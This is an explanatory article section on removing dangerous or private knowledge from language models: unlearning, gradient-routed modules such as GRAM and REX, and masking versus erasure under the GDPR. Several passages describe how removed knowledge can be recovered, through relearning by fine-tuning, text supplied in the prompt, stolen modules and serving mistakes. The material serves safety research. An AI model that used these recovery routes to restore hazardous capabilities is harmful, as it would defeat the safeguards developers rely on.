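Even when a module has no leakage, the model that remains after its removal can infer some of the removed facts, as in the Wikipedia experiment. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proposed WGA, study this problem in weight edits. If a developer makes a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but the model still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, it can derive the missing fact.

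They call a chain of facts like this a supporting path. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact, so the model's confidence in a path $P$ is

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is its confidence in fact $t$. Deep unlearning requires low confidence in the target fact and in every path that supports it.

Forgetting every supporting fact would meet this requirement but would destroy a lot of harmless knowledge. Their method, DUMIC, looks for the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path it has found, and uses the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of losing it. Suppose the model has these confidences:

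| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.9 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.7 |

The model can derive that Ron and Ginny are siblings through Arthur or through Molly. Removing all four facts on these paths carries a penalty of 3.3. The cut with the lowest penalty, 1.5, removes only the two facts about Ginny. This blocks both derivations, but it also removes the information about who Ginny's parents are.

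Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two models. They scored how thoroughly each edit weakened the supporting paths, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same. With NPO and a retain loss, Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Facts in the forget set | Weakening of paths | Nearby answers unchanged |
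|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| The targets and the cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

The path score is calculated from the model's confidence in each supporting fact, so it doesn't show whether the model would combine those facts to answer a question about siblings. Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting paths, so an average fact is probably harder to reconstruct.

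A derivable fact counts as residue only if the retrained reference cannot derive it. If a developer removes one source but others still name the parents, the reference can also derive that Ron and Ginny are siblings. That fact is therefore not residue, and deleting the information about Ginny's parents would move the model away from the reference. The same holds when a developer removes a whole subject, provided all the data belonging to it were taken out. If the model can still reconstruct something dangerous, the developer defined the subject too narrowly. Filtering, modules and weight edits all have this problem, and removing the chosen data more thoroughly does not solve it.

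In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a skill the remaining data can teach. They trained chess models on games without checks. When these models first encountered a check, they ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

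The models still lacked part of the skill. In a related test, a model read games that contained checks but was never trained to predict the replies to them. It put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. It had learned which replies were good but not that it had to reply. When Marosi and Antal added the missing training signal, a third of the model's probability moved away from those illegal moves within a million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model would need to learn the skill from scratch.

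To test whether the model would learn any rule quickly, the researchers also taught it a false rule of equal difficulty, made by shuffling the labels of the correct moves. The model needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one, so the earlier training had taught it something specific about responding to check.

The missing skill took less training to add as the models improved. Marosi and Antal withheld statements of countries' capitals from a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, then added them back at different points in its training. From the last three checkpoints, the model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that learning the capitals from scratch would take. Filtering, and any module removal that matches its effect, may therefore delay a determined attacker less as general ability grows.

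Weight edits did worse in the same study. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that started from the same score but had once had it. When training continued without replies to check, models edited with gradient ascent recovered most of the skill within 12 steps, while the never-trained models hardly changed. So the remaining data help both kinds of model, but the edited models also have what they learned before the edit.

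Small amounts of leftover training also speed up relearning. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as models that had trained on none. The leak in the SGTM example is much smaller, equivalent to about 0.13% of all the Spanish, and nobody has tested how much a leak of that size would speed up relearning.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

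A user can also put the missing knowledge straight into the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain why no removal from the weights can prevent this. They give the example of a model that defines animals by simple features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can describe a tiger as a big striped cat and ask questions about it. The model can then reason about tigers as if it had never lost the concept.

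This applies even to exact unlearning, since a model that never saw a tiger in training can follow the same description. Removing modules, filtering data and editing weights therefore share this weakness equally. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed the weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have it too.

Shumailov and colleagues limit the argument to dangerous or forbidden knowledge and exclude privacy. If a newspaper has had an article removed and a user pastes that article into the prompt, the model reveals nothing the user didn't already have. With dangerous knowledge, though, the harm may come from what the model does with the text, such as explaining it, correcting mistakes or adapting it to the user's equipment.

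Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect such filters to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context that the filter doesn't have.

Below the online summary of GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader raised the same issue, asking whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply pointed out that the question applies equally to data filtering and argued that both would still help. A company that hosts its own model can watch for large amounts of virology in the prompt and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. The model would also have to process perhaps millions of tokens of text to get that knowledge, which takes computation that a model with the knowledge in its weights wouldn't need.

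The argument about monitoring doesn't apply once the weights are public, because nobody can then see the prompts. The argument about cost still applies to public models, but it is weaker if better models need less text to fill in what they lack, as Marosi and Antal found for further training. The reply also covered only prompts and excluded continual learning. If a deployed model updated its shared weights on what users showed it, its users would in effect run a relearning test, and the knowledge would remain after the conversation ended.

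### When the boundary is missing or in the wrong place

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when the unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. We can see why in the model with two weights, where training on fact B alone gave an answer to fact A equal to the overlap between their inputs. If the overlap is 0.95, the shared weights already answer 0.95 on A, and the module learns only the missing 0.05. Deleting the module leaves exactly the retrained reference, which can still do almost everything the developer wanted to remove.

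If the developer instead extends the module to cover more of the overlap, the model loses wanted knowledge. Jin and colleagues observed this loss with REX. After REX removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in scores on a general exam, although they make up 15% of its questions. RMU caused a similar loss. In Gemma 4, where the two methods removed about the same amount, accuracy on those ten subjects was 60.4% after RMU and 59.8% after REX.

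Requests that match no module are a separate difficulty, and affect modules much more than weight edits. Ghosal and colleagues call them an open problem, noting that copyright claims might call for one source per publisher or author, while privacy requests might need one per document. A model with one mask per Wikipedia article can drop an article about a politician, but it has no mask for everything said about that politician in thousands of other articles. Switching off the masks for all those articles would also remove whatever else only they contain. Conversely, a single virology module is too broad if a journal wants just one paper removed.

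Developers can reduce the risk by defining more modules in advance. In experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of topic text the same. The model still performed well on the topics it kept, though deletion became slightly less effective with more topics. A company might receive far more than 20 removal requests.

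A developer can edit a model's weights at any time to target any forget set they can assemble. The owner of a modular model can therefore use a weight edit for unexpected removal requests, but this is the weaker form of removal. A third option is REX, which adds experts to an existing model, though in Intern-S2 most of the knowledge stayed outside those experts.

### Training that comes after the separation

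Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, and often with reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether this extra training would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules and its core. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs, and suggest adding a penalty during later training to keep each source's knowledge in place.

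Later training could weaken the separation. In the two-weight example with SGTM's rules, the shared weights were (0.6, 0.8) and the module was (0.4, −0.3), so the combined answer to A was 1 and deleting the module reduced it to 0.6. Suppose the correct answer to A rises to 1.5 in later training, which updates both sets of weights equally. Each set takes half of the increase, so the shared weights become (0.85, 0.8) and deleting the module now leaves an answer of 0.85.

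REX provides the most direct evidence so far. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned models and fine-tuned all the weights on 250 million tokens of instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science parts. Then they deleted the experts again. They gave models edited with nine other methods, including RMU, the same fine-tuning. These are the scores on hazardous biology:

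| Model | REX, before and after | RMU, before and after | Original model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 78.8% |

REX held up much better than RMU, but nearly half of the score it removed came back in Intern-S2. On cybersecurity, the score after REX rose by less than five points in every model, and REX's lead over the best weight edit ranged from only 1.5 points to 13.3.

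Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which keeps sending text on the dangerous subject to the new experts, so removing those experts also removes most of what the model learns from that text. GRAM has no such router, so it would need labels on the later training data or have to treat the data as unlabelled and switch on every module.

The comparison favours REX in one respect, because its experts were attached during fine-tuning and could absorb the updates. That is realistic for a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the experts, so these figures don't show how well the removal would withstand that person's fine-tuning. The nine weight edits also didn't include the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, which had resisted retraining best in earlier tests.

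REX may also be a poor guide to modules planned before pretraining. Its original weights already held the dangerous knowledge, and RMU, which was used to remove it, is a type of edit that later training often reverses. SGTM and GRAM should leave less to recover in the shared weights, but nobody has yet reported how instruction tuning affects either.

Gradient routing does work after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies it to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, both larger than any model in the pretraining experiments. But the removable part collects behaviour learned during this later training, so the paper's experiments don't test whether a module from pretraining stays separate.

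## What changes when knowledge is detached and kept, not destroyed?

So far, the aim has been to make removed knowledge hard to recover, but some developers would prefer to make recovery easy for authorized users only. A vetted biosecurity laboratory may need a model that knows advanced virology, while the developer's public chatbot should not know it. A weight edit is meant to destroy the knowledge in the copy it changes, so the developer has to keep the original and run two models to serve both. With a module, the developer can serve both with one model by switching the module on for the laboratory and off for everyone else.

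### One model, many sets of capabilities

Roland and colleagues call each combination of subjects a capability profile. In GRAM, a profile is a setting of 0 or 1 for each module. With $n$ modules, one training run gives $2^n$ profiles, so four modules give 16. Restoring a subject means changing its module's setting from 0 to 1. If the developer had filtered the subject out of the training data instead, the model would have to learn it from scratch.

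Companies now control access in cruder ways. They train models to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to block dangerous ones, but the knowledge stays in the weights and a clever prompt may bring it out. They also reserve some models for vetted users. Roland and colleagues point out that this gives everyone else a model that is weaker at everything. With modules, the serving software controls which ones are on, and nothing a user types can change this, so an attacker would have to target the accounts or the servers instead.

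A user without access to a module still gets an answer rather than a refusal. Roland and colleagues gave their children's-story model an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside. With the module for alien stories on, he found a small glowing alien in the yard, and with it off, he saw tiny robots working in the fields. That is harmless in a story, but a doctor whose account lacked virology might get a fluent wrong answer with no sign that anything was missing. A developer would probably have to tell users which subjects are turned off.

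Switching a module off also doesn't set a fixed limit on the knowledge available to the user. The compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models are still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A developer who wants the public version to stay below some level of danger has to check each new model.

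A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues tested this by multiplying one module's output by a number $t$ between 0 and 1, with the other modules off:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + t\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

In models with 800 million parameters, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily with $t$, the factor multiplying the module's weights, and reached about 0.98 at full strength. The ratio on general text stayed near 1. LoRA adapters on a filtered base model could be scaled in the same way, up to a ratio of about 0.95. The two-weight example shows why scaling the module can leave other answers unchanged. Under SGTM's rules, the shared weights were (0.6, 0.8) and the module was (0.4, −0.3), so the answer to fact A is $0.6 + 0.4t$ and the answer to fact B is 1 for every $t$.

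The use of a half-strength module is less clear. The compute ratio is an average over text, so it doesn't show which facts come back first. The method doesn't separate safe virology from dangerous virology, and half strength may just make the model less sure of both. A developer who wants to offer textbook virology without laboratory methods would need two modules.

### Do the modules work together?

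The count of 16 profiles is correct only if modules still work when several are on. They might not, because GRAM never trains with more than one module on when all the text has labels. Roland and colleagues therefore compared their 800-million-parameter models with only the virology module on and with all four on. GRAM performed about equally well on virology in both cases. But when they added all four LoRA adapters to the base model together, its compute ratio fell on every kind of text they measured.

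The difference has no clear explanation. One untested possibility is that the adapters learn the same corrections. Suppose all four subjects need the same correction to some token's score, say +1, because their texts share a technical style. Each adapter trains separately on a frozen base, so each may learn the full correction, and together they add 4 instead of 1. In GRAM, half of the labelled subject batches also update the core, so the core can learn what the subjects have in common and leave less for the modules to duplicate.

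The result held on average over three training runs, but it covers only part of the claim. The published comparison includes only profiles with one module or all four on, while ten of the 16 profiles have two or three on. The researchers measured the loss on each subject's own text and didn't test tasks that need two subjects at once, such as securing the control software of a nuclear plant. In an online summary, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe this result and the one with missing labels as "two isolated experiments" that may not hold in general.

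Using several modules also costs more. With all four on, the MLP layers are about 40% larger than an ordinary model's.

### The knowledge still has to be guarded

Someone who steals a complete GRAM model can switch on every module without any training. The model's resistance to fine-tuning protects only copies from which the developer has removed the module. A developer who edits a model's weights but keeps the original faces the same risk. Filtering the training data avoids this risk because no copy of the model contains the knowledge.

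Modules are also small. Each takes up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight in the 800-million-parameter model, and about 700 megabytes in the 5-billion-parameter model. The developer can keep a file of that size on a few well-guarded servers, but a thief can also copy it quickly. If the developer had already published the rest of the model, anyone with a leaked module could restore the missing subject.

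Mistakes in serving could have the same effect as theft on a smaller scale. A wrong entry in an account database would give a user the wrong profile. Caching could cause a subtler mistake. To save computation, servers often store intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Results computed with the virology module on contain that module's contributions, so the server must not reuse them for a user without access.

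Testing also becomes harder, because each profile behaves like a different model and a developer who offered all 16 would have to check each one for safety. Authorised users can also pass on what they learn. Roland and colleagues appeal to the security principle of least privilege, giving each user only what their task requires. This limits the damage any one account can do, but only if the modules match what users need. The developer has to choose the modules' boundaries before training, and a single virology module can't give a hospital knowledge of diagnosis without also giving it laboratory methods.

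### Masking, zeroing and deleting

"Removing" a module can mean three operations. Masking multiplies the module's output by zero while the model runs, and leaves its weights in place. Zeroing overwrites the weights with zeros in one copy of the model, or cuts them out of the file. Deleting every stored copy means also deleting the weights from backups, checkpoints saved during training and any copies the developer gave to others.

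| Operation | Who can still restore the knowledge without training | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Anyone who controls the serving software or has the weights | Hosted access |
| Zeroing in one copy | Anyone who has another copy of the module | Open-weight release |
| Deleting every copy | Nobody, unless the developer missed a copy | Legal duty to erase |

Masking suits hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can mask modules for some users' requests and not for others. It offers no protection in an open-weight release, where anyone who downloads the weights can undo it. Roland and colleagues suggest removing the dual-use modules before distribution. The developer could still keep a complete copy for trusted users. However, released weights can't be recalled, so they have to withstand whatever fine-tuning people try in later years.

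Deleting every copy of a module still leaves the training data, which the developer could use to train the module again. A developer who has to erase the information must therefore deal with the data too.

Deletion is practical in only some modular designs. It is simple in FlexOlmo, where each expert belongs to one data owner. In NULLs, articles share neurons, so the developer may have to mask an article instead of deleting it. Each mask is derived from the article's title, so anyone with the weights and the title could then restore the article.

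### Would a switched-off module count as erased?

Detaching a module that holds personal data, but keeping it, probably doesn't count as erasing the data under European Union law. Article 17 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if that person asks and one of several grounds applies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists these grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Article 17 doesn't explain what it means to erase something from a model's weights.

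The closest official guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB advises regulators that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It considers a model anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining anyone's personal data from the training set through the model. The chance must be insignificant for both direct extraction and ordinary queries, considering any means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

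A masked module does badly on this test, because the developer can switch it back on by changing a single setting. The EDPB notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may reduce what queries reveal but do not prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model. The GDPR has a separate right to restriction of processing, for data that an organisation keeps but may use only in limited ways. Masking looks more like restriction than erasure. If the developer zeroes the module in the served copy but keeps a backup, the backup still contains the data.

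A developer can make the best case for erasure by deleting every copy of the module and the person's data in the training set. But the developer would still need evidence that the shared weights hold none of that data. The EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

The law is unsettled on several points. The EDPB's opinion is mainly about whether a model contains personal data and whether a developer may process them, so applying it to an erasure request requires further inference. The EDPB lists unlearning and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as extra safeguards that can help a developer justify its use of the data, but doesn't say that they satisfy Article 17. It doesn't discuss removable modules.

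If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. Regulators must consider whether an order is proportionate, including whether it is technically and financially feasible. Modules might therefore help a developer by giving the regulator a milder option than destroying the model. They would also make it harder for the developer to argue that deletion is impractical.

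In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation under which a published model may have a different legal status from the copy the developer keeps. The same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A model released without a module might therefore be anonymous for the people who download it, even though the developer who kept the module still holds personal data. That would help with the release but not with the developer's own duty to erase. The draft could change, since the public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*.

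Regulators may be wary of substitutes for deletion. Some have found organisations answering erasure requests with ineffective anonymisation, according to IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*. However, organisations sometimes have to balance the right to erasure against other rights and freedoms. A regulator or court could therefore reject a request and let a developer keep some data, but that wouldn't mean masking had erased it.

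### Use in commercial models

GRAM is still a research method. AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that GRAM has not been applied to any of its production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be." The statement was still on Anthropic's website on 6 October 2026, and no later announcement has changed it.

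For now, Anthropic relies on refusal training and on classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. It says it is studying GRAM because these safeguards are difficult to make robust without making the models worse at harmless requests. But it hasn't tested GRAM at the size of its largest models or in the process it uses to train commercial models.
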